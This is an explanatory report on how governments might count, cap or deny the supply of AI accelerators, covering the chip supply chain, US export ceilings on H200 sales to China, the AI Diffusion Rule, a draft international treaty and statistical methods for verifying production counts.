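# Counting, capping and denying: three ways to control the supply of AI chips

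## How AI chips are made and why governments want to control their supply

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip package that performs the calculations for training and running AI models. Data centres hold thousands of them. Almost all advanced accelerators depend on a few companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so governments take an interest in those companies. A government that could read such a company's production records would learn how many accelerators exist. With authority over the company, it could limit how many the company makes, or forbid it to supply a particular country. A company may suit one of these purposes but not another, depending largely on what it contributes to the finished accelerator and on who is trying to control whom.

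### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designed the H100, an accelerator it announced in 2022, but owns no chip factory. Its engineers used electronic design automation software, which turns the description of a circuit into a layout of transistors. The leading suppliers of this software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American. Nvidia is the largest designer of accelerators, but AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei also design their own.

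A mask maker first writes each layer of the chip's layout onto a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern. The factory coats a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, and a lithography machine projects the pattern onto the coating. The finest layers of advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that print with it. Older machines handle the coarser layers. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, listed EUV machines, the best of the older machines, photomasks and photoresists among the "chokepoints" in China's chip supply, meaning things China needed for advanced chips and could buy only from the United States and its allies.

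TSMC, in Taiwan, made the H100's logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures logic dies to other companies' designs. It prints a layer on a wafer, etches it, deposits new material and repeats the process for dozens of layers over several months, then cuts the wafer into dies. The H100's die is unusually large, at 814 square millimetres, so only about 60 fit on a wafer, and defects spoil some of those. TSMC fabricates almost all the world's advanced logic, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of ways to enforce international AI agreements. One exception is the Chinese foundry SMIC, which makes logic dies for Huawei without EUV machines.

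A country's share of total chip production is a poor measure of its ability to make AI chips. Khan put China's share of world production capacity at 20 percent in 2020 and the American share at 10 percent. Yet the most advanced chips China made at the time were at the "14 nm" level, three generations behind the best, and it made only a small number of them. Most of the world's chips go into cars, appliances and phones, and a factory that makes those chips may be unable to make AI accelerators.

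Without fast memory close by, a logic die running AI would spend most of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically. The H100 has five working stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes in total. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

Advanced packaging then combines the logic die and the memory stacks into an accelerator. For the H100, TSMC mounts them side by side on a thin, finely wired slab of silicon, using a process it calls CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC for this step at comparable scale or yield.

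Engineers test the dies while they are still on the wafer, because packaging a bad die would waste the expensive memory placed beside it, and then test the finished package. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States supply most of the test machines. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, then fit the accelerators into servers, typically eight H100s to a machine. Many more companies can assemble servers than can make HBM. The servers go to a data centre, where the operator connects them to one another, to a large power supply and to cooling equipment.

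AI chip production depends on a few companies, but the finished chips are spread more widely. One company makes the EUV machines, one makes nearly all the logic dies and does most of the advanced packaging, and three make the memory. Koopmanschap and Barten, who draw on data from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI also searched for the buildings that house the chips, covering only large facilities, and located 15 percent of the stock.

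### Computing capacity and the H100-equivalent

A bare number of chips is a poor guide to what their owner can do, because accelerators differ so much in speed. Analysts therefore convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, and the capacity of a mixed stock is

*H* = Σ *nᵢ* × (*sᵢ* / *s*),

where *nᵢ* is the number of chips of type *i*, *sᵢ* is the speed of that type and *s* is the speed of an H100. By Nvidia's specifications the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China, performs about 148 trillion, and the newer B200 about 2,250 trillion. A hundred thousand H20s therefore come to 15,000 H100-equivalents, and a hundred thousand B200s to roughly 230,000.

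The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because the ratio between chips changes with the number format. Some chips gain more speed than others from working in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, so a rule that uses the unit has to specify the format. The unit also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 and so counts as one H100-equivalent, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data faster, which makes it better at running large models.

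Governments care about capacity because it is linked to what AI models can do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the general performance of AI models improves predictably as developers apply more computing power to them. The amount of computing used to train a model is the chips' combined speed multiplied by the time they run. A developer that runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40 percent of their full speed performs about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Doing the same in 100 days would take about 67,000 H20s or 4,400 B200s, ignoring the difficulty of connecting them. A government that limited a rival, or itself, to a fixed number of chips would achieve little if the chips kept getting faster.

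Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. They equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about one kilowatt each. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so a data centre of a given size can hide more computing capacity every year.

Governments also focus on hardware because a chip is in one place and works for one operator, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, and two people can use the same copy at once. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is well suited to government control because large amounts of it are detectable, sellers can deny it to buyers, officials can measure it, and its supply chain is concentrated. They also warn that this control weakens as better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computing power, and that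 some dangerous models may never need much.

Their claim about quantity, that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified", is surely right for a chip on a test bench but much less clear for a country. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, even though no one has had a treaty to evade.

### Keeping chips from a rival, and limiting everyone

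Governments might want to control this supply in two quite different political situations.

Today, a group of states keeps chips, or the means of making them, from a rival. Khan made an early case for this approach. China had given 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies to factories and 17 percent to designers, but only 8 percent to equipment and materials, so its new factories would still need foreign machines. If the United States and its allies withheld those machines, China would have to keep importing advanced chips, and the exporters would have some influence over how it used them. Khan wanted sales for peaceful commercial use to continue, with controls on the military and on uses such as surveillance. American policy has since gone further. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, according to remarks by Treasury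 Secretary Scott Bessent reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

This kind of control doesn't require the rival's cooperation. The exporting states need to agree among themselves and watch for smuggling, but they don't have to prove to anyone how many chips they make for their own use. Even if some chips get through, the control can still slow the rival down. The usual objection is that it gives the rival a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Bessent attributed the small number of Chinese orders for the H200 to such an effort, though he thought China was "probably many years behind".

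In the other situation, states agree to limit themselves, perhaps because they all fear the consequences of a race to more powerful systems, and each must convince the others that it complies. There is no working example of this in AI. A leak is more serious here because a state that suspects its rival of secretly stockpiling chips has a reason to do the same, and suspicion alone can make the agreement fail.

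Geography makes a mutual limit harder to verify. The bottlenecks in the supply chain lie almost entirely in the United States and countries friendly to it, which makes it easier to shut China out. But under a mutual limit, China would need assurance about plants in Taiwan and South Korea that its own officials have never inspected, and it has little reason to take Washington's word for what they produce. The United States would need the same assurance about SMIC's plants and any others China has by then.

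Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building, and production halts at any plant the inspectors cannot track. They expect this would work today because there are so few plants, and they consider it easier than finding chips that have already been hidden. But they assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, a significant omission when the plants belong to a rival's allies. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that they compare, six would track chip production and only two, including a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would cap it.

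### The debate of autumn 2026

Mutual limits were a subject for researchers until 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call, though it was unclear how far the companies would go (*Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, The Business Times, 2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

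The call was about the pace of development and involved chips only indirectly. Leicht and Singer (2026) pointed out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry had yet to agree on what a slower pace would mean. It might mean a threshold for what models can do, a rule on allocating computing power, or a division of resources between running current models and developing new ones. Singer called the science of verification "nascent". Amodei suggested checking compliance by placing independent evaluators inside the companies. That might satisfy competitors in one country, but it is less clear whether Beijing would accept evaluators' reports from San Francisco, or Washington reports from Hangzhou. Physical things such as chips and factories therefore start to look attractive for checking compliance between countries.

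President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, arguing that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might be out of reach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute the dismissal to the rivalry with Washington, and think Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies begin to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

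The two governments were still talking, but about narrower issues. On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not up for negotiation. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two presidents agreed to set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI risks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

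Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the vaguer Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted more coordination against AI's security risks and AI that "always remains under human control". Beijing's summary of the meeting left out chip controls, and a new American rule tightening China's access to AI chips took effect the same day, as AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported. Neither government had by then announced anything that would limit how many AI chips its own side makes. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

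## What counting, capping and denying each mean

Suppose a plant sells accelerators to several buyers over a year, with *qᵢ* going to buyer *i*. Its total supply is then *Q* = Σ *qᵢ*. A government can do three things with these numbers.

Counting means estimating the total, *Q*, without changing any of the quantities. An inspector who only counts doesn't need to know who the buyers are, because the total is the same however they share it.

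Capping means keeping the total, *Q*, at or below a limit, *L*. A cap doesn't restrict how the total is divided among buyers, so a single buyer may receive any amount from zero to *L*.

Denying means setting *qᵢ* to zero for each buyer on a list. It restricts those buyers' quantities but not the sum. The government has to recognise the listed buyers, even when they order through a front company, but it doesn't need to know how many chips the plant makes.

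A cap depends on a count, because nobody can tell whether *Q* is below *L* without estimating *Q*. A verified cap, which other governments can check for themselves, depends on a count that those governments believe.

### The three measures at one plant

Let the plant make 1,000,000 accelerators a year, of which buyer A takes 600,000, B takes 300,000 and C takes 100,000.

An accurate count gives 1,000,000. The total would be the same if C had taken 900,000 and the others had shared the rest, so a government worried about C in particular learns very little from it.

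A cap of 800,000 forces the plant to make 200,000 fewer chips, but it doesn't determine which buyers get fewer. If the plant cuts every order by 20%, A gets 480,000, B gets 240,000 and C gets 80,000. If it sells to the highest bidder, C can keep its 100,000 by paying more, and could in principle buy all 800,000, because the cap alone doesn't stop C from buying.

The effect of denying chips to C depends on whether A and B want the chips that C would have bought. Suppose first that chips are scarce. A wants 700,000 and B wants 400,000, so the three buyers together want 1,200,000, which is more than the plant can supply. When the government forbids sales to C, A and B buy the 100,000 chips that C would have bought. C gets none, and the total is still 1,000,000.

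Now suppose A and B already have all the chips they want. The plant has no other buyer for C's 100,000 chips, so it makes 900,000 instead. Denying C has reduced the total number of chips made, but only as a side effect.

| Measure | Total when A and B want more | Total when A and B want no more | Can C buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a count | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Cap of 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 | Yes |
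| Denial of C | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | No |
| Cap and denial together | 800,000 | 800,000 | No |

More generally, let *K* be the most the plant can make and *D* the total number its buyers want. With no restriction the plant sells min(*K*, *D*), and with a cap of *L* it sells min(*K*, *D*, *L*). With a denial it sells min(*K*, *D′*), where *D′* is the demand from buyers who are not on the list. Denial therefore lowers the total only if *D′* is smaller than *K*. For example, if A and B wanted 950,000 between them, denying C would reduce the plant's sales by 50,000.

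Even that loss may not last. A plant with idle machines can cut its prices, and A and B may then buy some of what C would have bought, or they may order more next year anyway. A denial does not forbid this, so a rival that saw the total fall to 900,000 could not be sure it would stay there. By contrast, a cap of 800,000 would have no immediate effect if all three buyers together wanted only 700,000 chips, but it would stop the plant from making more than 800,000 later.

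These sums are for one plant, and a rule applies only to the plants it covers. If C can buy from a second plant or build its own, denial at the first may have little effect on it, and a cap at the first does not limit the world's supply.

### Ceilings on sales to China

Governments often let a buyer have some chips but not as many as it wants. This ceiling on one term of the sum, *qᵢ* ≤ *uᵢ*, is best understood as partial denial. The government refuses the buyer everything above *uᵢ*, and in a shortage other buyers take the refused chips. If C's ceiling were 50,000, A and B would buy the other 50,000 and the plant would still make 1,000,000. Ceilings cap the total only if every buyer has one, in which case *Q* cannot exceed Σ *uᵢ*.

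The American terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China are of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, used to presume that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review from 15 January 2026 for chips with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, while the newer B200 did not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

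An exporter also had to show that its sales of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, would be no more than half its sales of the same chip to customers in the United States. Both totals covered the period from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application.

Suppose A is American, C is Chinese and B is neither. C's ceiling is then 300,000, three times what it now buys. If A raised its purchases to 800,000, C's ceiling would rise to 400,000. B's purchases don't affect the ceiling. Because the ceiling rises with American sales, it doesn't limit the total.

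The same rule had a condition that could matter more in a shortage: the exporter had to certify that its Chinese sales would not delay any American customer's order beyond normal lead times or take foundry capacity from American users. If A wanted 700,000 chips and could get only 600,000, a strict reading would leave nothing for C. So the American terms allowed C up to half of A's quantity when there were enough chips, but came close to full denial in a shortage.

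Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, calculated that the 50 percent rule could allow up to 2 million H200 sales. They thought this too generous because they estimated that America had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China. They proposed a ceiling that would keep the ratio at perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, and reported that Representative John Moolenaar wanted sales to stop whenever it fell below 10 to 1. Under either limit, officials would have to count the chips China already has to know when to deny sales, but estimates of Huawei's 2025 production ranged from 200,000 chips to about 800,000.

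By March 2026, American officials had discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's comparable MI325 counting towards the same limit, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). The January rule contained no such limit, but licensing records that became public in November suggest that officials did apply one, in a looser form.

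Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Sellers asked to send 948,950 to Alibaba and its affiliates and received approval for 75,000, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026). The same figure recurs throughout the records, which BIS compiled on 11 May. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 AMD chips each for a ByteDance subsidiary and a Tencent subsidiary.

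ByteDance and Tencent could therefore receive 150,000 chips each, twice what the plan reported by Bloomberg would have allowed. If 75,000 was a limit, officials seem to have applied it to each supplier or each legal entity. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) instead reported in August that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The BIS records are better evidence of what the bureau had approved by May, although it may have amended the licences since.

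BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped" because the chips had US approval but had not been delivered. The Chinese government was stricter than the American one. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s by November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology, had withheld permission for large-scale imports.

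Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that the company was no longer shipping them. So the American ceilings took effect as licence terms, but the Chinese government's own limit was the one that constrained these buyers.

### National allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

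The Biden administration had drawn up a much wider set of caps in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes them in detail. Eighteen close allies and chip-making countries could buy without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Most countries were in between, and each received an allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027.

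BIS set the allocations in TPP, so they limited computing capacity rather than the number of chips. A country that bought only B200s would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips.

For the middle tier as a whole, this looks close to a cap. A hundred such countries could together take about 5 million H100-equivalents under their allocations. But the rule had two large exceptions. A buyer could order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence. It had to notify BIS, but the order did not count against its country's allocation. Thirty buyers each placing one order of the maximum size would have exceeded a country's allocation. Companies that met strict security requirements could also apply for their own limit, which rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

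The rule put no ceiling on sales to the top tier or within the United States, so it could not limit the world total, and its drafters did not want it to. CSIS describes the allocations as a way to leave fewer surplus chips in third countries from which they might reach China. The ceilings on countries such as India and Switzerland were meant to make it more effective to deny chips to China.

American cloud companies that wanted to build freely abroad would have had to keep at least half their AI computing capacity in the United States and place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Like the 50 percent rule for the H200, these were limits on shares, so a company that doubled its total capacity could have doubled what it had in each country.

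The allocations never restricted a shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained at the time that the rule took effect on publication, but that exporters had 120 days to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the administration also told BIS officials not to enforce it.

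GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the announcement had only begun the process of rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and was not a final action. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted in mid-2026 that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that BIS was still not enforcing it. Officials have never applied the rule, so it is not an example of a working limit on chip supply.

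### A complete halt, and a licence that requires reports

If a government sets *L* at zero, every *qᵢ* must be zero too. A complete halt in production is therefore both a cap and a denial of everyone, and it is the only case in which capping and denying are the same.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that nobody should build an AI system smarter than humans until it is possible to do so safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft an agreement that would let chip production continue under inspection. They suggest that states could ban all production of new AI chips if inspection proved unworkable or smuggling impossible to prevent.

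A ban would give smugglers no new chips to divert, but it would also forgo whatever useful work those chips would have done. Inspectors would still have to confirm that plants had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. Their task would be simpler in one respect, since any new accelerator they found would be a violation and they would not have to work out a total. A ban would also leave existing chips in place.

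A licence that requires reports is a way of counting if officials approve every complete application, but it is also a means of denial if they can refuse. The AI Diffusion Rule's treatment of small orders was a way of counting, since the buyer notified BIS and the sale went ahead.

The January 2026 rule combined the two. An applicant had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how many of the chips it had shipped to American customers, who would use the exported chips remotely from China, Russia and several other countries, and how the Chinese buyer would secure them. An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each batch before it left the United States. BIS could check any of this by any method, and could still reject the application.

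These figures are an incomplete count, so BIS could not add them up to get *Q*. They cover American and Chinese sales of chips that somebody has applied to export to China, but leave out sales of the same chips to third countries and all sales of faster models such as the B200.

The reports also go only to the US government, and American law normally keeps licensing information confidential. Outsiders saw the approvals for China only because the chairman of a congressional committee used a special power to release them. Even if the reports were complete and accurate, the Chinese government could use them to learn how many chips American companies had bought only if the US government shared them and Chinese officials believed them.

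### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers chip production, and its seven paragraphs include counting, capping and denying. To carry it out, a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would make the main decisions.

Paragraph 1 provides for the chip-by-chip tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, and also covers the making of HBM. This is a demanding form of counting. For a basic count, inspectors would need only the number of chips that left the factory. The draft also requires them to know each chip's destination, because a later article would have inspectors check what the chips are being used for.

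Paragraph 2 adds the halt at plants that inspectors cannot track. The halt is better described as a penalty that protects the count than as a cap, because it stops output at those plants but sets no limit on total output. If the plant in the example had a competitor that kept inspectors out, the competitor would have to stop, but the original plant could expand to serve the competitor's customers, and the total might not change. Paragraph 3 covers the end of monitoring, which would come once inspectors had overseen a plant's closure or conversion.

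Paragraph 4 sets different trade rules for chips and for the machines that make them. Sales of AI chips among members (4a) would have a presumption of approval, and the Technical Body would track each chip, so the licence would serve mainly to count chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment among members (4b) would have no such presumption, and the Executive Council would have to approve them by consensus after weighing the risk that the recipient might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. The United States and China could therefore each refuse the other equipment while both were members in good standing. Scher and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a plant can go on producing chips for many more, even after its owner has withdrawn.

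Sales of either chips or equipment to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial (4c). This is denying as defined above, but with room for exceptions. Under paragraph 5, members could send other advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to outsiders only with the Technical Body's authorisation and tracking. Members could trade those goods freely among themselves (paragraph 6).

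Only paragraph 7 is about the total number of chips. It would allow the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips are made each year, so that no member could build up enough capacity for a rapid breakout. The limits would leave room for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". The draft gives no figure or formula for the limit, and the Council would not have to set one.

So the agreement would count and deny from the start, and cap only if the Council later decided to. Koopmanschap and Barten fairly describe it as a proposal to cap production, since it gives the Council the power to do so. But until the Council used that power, members whose plants accepted inspection could make as many AI chips as they liked. The draft can leave production uncapped at first because its main limit is on use. It forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ operations, however many chips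 they own.

Nuclear agreements also separate denying, capping and counting. Scher and colleagues cite Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer their weapons to anyone, as a precedent for denying outsiders access. That article doesn't limit how many weapons those states keep. The 1991 START treaty capped the United States and the Soviet Union at 6,000 deployed warheads each. Each government needed to check the other's numbers, so inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

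### Two earlier distinctions

Before anyone drafted a chip treaty, Sastry and colleagues distinguished three things that a government can do better if it controls computing power. Visibility means tracking and assessing how people develop and use advanced AI. Allocation means influencing which systems get built, when and by whom. Enforcement means making people comply with rules.

Counting, for example through an international register of AI chips, is one form of visibility, which also covers what the chips are doing. Capping and denying both fall under allocation. In the definition of allocation, "when" suggests a cap and "by whom" suggests a denial. Only the list of possible policies separates the two, with one item for "changing the overall pace of AI progress" and another for redistributing AI development among countries.

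A government may have to enforce any of the three, whether a reporting duty, a cap or a denial. Sastry and colleagues discuss "compute caps" under enforcement, but they mean physical limits on how many chips an operator can connect together. Such limits restrict the size of a single cluster, but a plant could comply and still sell twice as many chips by supplying twice as many clusters.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman drew a different distinction in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), between two ways states exploit international networks. When most traffic passes through a few hubs, a state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect") and can cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange payments across borders. After the attacks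 of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

The chokepoint effect is denial. The panopticon effect resembles counting, but American investigators wanted to know who was paying whom and had little use for the total volume of payments. They also had every reason to keep what they learned to themselves. For a verified cap, a government needs a reliable total that its rival can also see, and it may not need customer names.

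Neither of Farrell and Newman's two concepts corresponds to a cap. Their theory doesn't need one, because it is about states that use networks against their adversaries. A state that wants to hurt Iran gains nothing by limiting the total number of payments, including those made by its own banks. States consider limiting the total only when they want to restrain themselves as well.

Neither scheme separates capping the total supply from denying particular buyers, and the popular word "chokepoint" makes the two easy to confuse. Khan classed goods such as EUV machines as chokepoints because the exporters could withhold them from one country. That doesn't establish whether controlling the same goods would help anyone limit the number of AI chips in the world.

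## What makes a count reliable enough for other governments

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap world production of AI chips at 10 million next year, and in December the manufacturers report that they made exactly 10 million. The report may be true, but officials in both countries still have to decide whether to believe it.

Four conditions matter to other governments, and a count that meets only three of them can still be worthless. Every chip has to pass through a place where someone counts (coverage). The things counted there have to correspond to accelerators (correspondence). The error has to be small, and the governments have to know how small (known error). The evidence has to come from someone other than the producer (independence).

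### How a count fails

A count can miss chips made at plants that inspectors don't visit. Even if inspectors recorded every accelerator that left TSMC, they would not narrow the fourfold range in estimates of Huawei's output, because Huawei's chips use logic dies from SMIC. A count can also miss chips from a plant that inspectors do visit, if some of the output leaves by a gate they don't watch. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras partly for this reason. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, these help to show that material has followed its planned route and passed the correct measurement points.

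Wafers are easier to count than chips because there are fewer of them, but an inspector still has to convert the wafer count into a chip count. At 60 dies per wafer, ten thousand wafers hold 600,000 H100 dies, of which 480,000 work if the yield is 80% and 360,000 if it is 60%. An inspector who knows the exact number of wafers but has to guess the yield could be wrong by 120,000 chips.

Even a count of finished chips can mislead if the limit is on computing capacity. Broadcom supplies Google with TPUs, Google's own accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The combined capacity of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer models are faster.

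Inspectors can't interpret a discrepancy unless they know how large the error in a count could be. If manufacturers declare 10 million chips and inspectors count 10.4 million, the difference might be 400,000 secret chips or only counting error, and governments will probably believe whatever they already suspected.

Independence matters because an audit of the producer's books will find a hidden chip only if the producer recorded it. Site visits are better, but people can deceive inspectors too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors visit data centres abroad, read the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare them with those reported to the US export-licensing office. It cites a case in which a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. It suggests that companies name their representatives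 in advance so that inspectors can check credentials on arrival. Under a mutual limit, though, the government that issues the credentials might itself be deceiving the inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore assume an adversary that could spend billions of dollars on defeating the inspections.

### Following chips from the plant to the data centre

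Most proposals begin with declarations. Scher and Thiergart would have companies register their production plants with a central verifier. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers production in Article VI and would also require each member to register every cluster of chips above a small size, with its location, the type and quantity of chips, and their serial numbers where available. Members would update the register at least every 90 days. A declaration doesn't prove what an owner has, but it commits the owner to details that an inspector can check and may find to be false.

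Inventory audits test whether the listed chips are present. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, inspectors would check a random sample of the serial numbers. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% missing, a sample of 299 gives a 95% chance of finding one.

Checking that listed chips are in the building reveals any that are missing, but someone who breaks a production limit has chips that aren't on any list. To find those, inspectors have to take chips from the packing line or from shipments and look them up in the register. If a plant declared 10 million chips and made 10.66 million, about 6% would be unlisted, and a random sample of 50 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. A competent cheat would try to keep the unlisted chips away from anywhere inspectors take samples.

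That is the argument for watching the plants continuously. Scher and Thiergart describe using inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and isn't making or shipping anything unauthorised. They estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Scher and colleagues think most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which probably runs at only two or three plants. The same plants may also make phone chips, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to tell the two apart easily for now, because AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and large units for multiplying matrices.

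After that, each company that stores a component or passes it on adds to its custody records, so that every chip has an unbroken history from fabrication to installation. The draft treaty would also require 14 days' notice before any transfer and approval by the treaty's technical body, and it would give inspectors the right to watch. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction. If the same rule covered dies that fail testing at the plant, a manufacturer could not write off good dies as scrap and sell them secretly.

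Custody records are reliable only if the labels on the chips are. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers would not stop a determined adversary from, for example, putting the same number on two chips. A secret cryptographic key inside each chip would be harder to copy. They consider this approach highly feasible but one to three years away, because it is unclear how well existing chips protect such keys.

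Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about the plants. They rate the feasibility of fab inspection and continuous monitoring as "High", with less than a year of preparation needed. They rate tracking raw materials and component parts as "Medium", with one to three years of preparation, partly because many of the materials may not be specific to AI. They drew these rough estimates from the literature and discussions with experts, and assumed that governments badly want the agreement to work.

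*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses whether states could verify several families of AI agreement. It concludes that they cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Its summary table has no row for a limit on chip production. The nearest entry is an agreement to share AI chips with another state, which the paper considers already verifiable if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse.

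*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification. Some are on the chip, some are in equipment around it, and some depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Most of this verification is meant to find out what chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists the paper among the proposals that would track chip production, but not among the three that would inspect fabs.

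The case that inspectors could soon count chips at the plants depends mainly on Scher and Thiergart, and on Koopmanschap and Barten, who also expect tracking from fabrication onwards to work today. The case is plausible because counting chips doesn't require proving what they have computed, which Harack and colleagues identify as the central difficulty.

### How much hidden production a test can find

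Inspectors may still have to estimate part of the total, for instance by inferring a plant's output from the number of wafers it started processing. The larger the error in that estimate, the more cheating can go undetected.

Suppose manufacturers declare 10 million chips, and the inspectors' own estimate has a standard error, *σ*, of 2%, or 200,000 chips. Even if the declaration is true, the estimate will rarely be exactly 10 million, so the inspectors need an alarm level high enough that honest manufacturers seldom set it off. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate exceeds the true value by more than 1.645*σ* only 5% of the time, so true declarations would set off an alarm at 10,329,000 chips 5% of the time.

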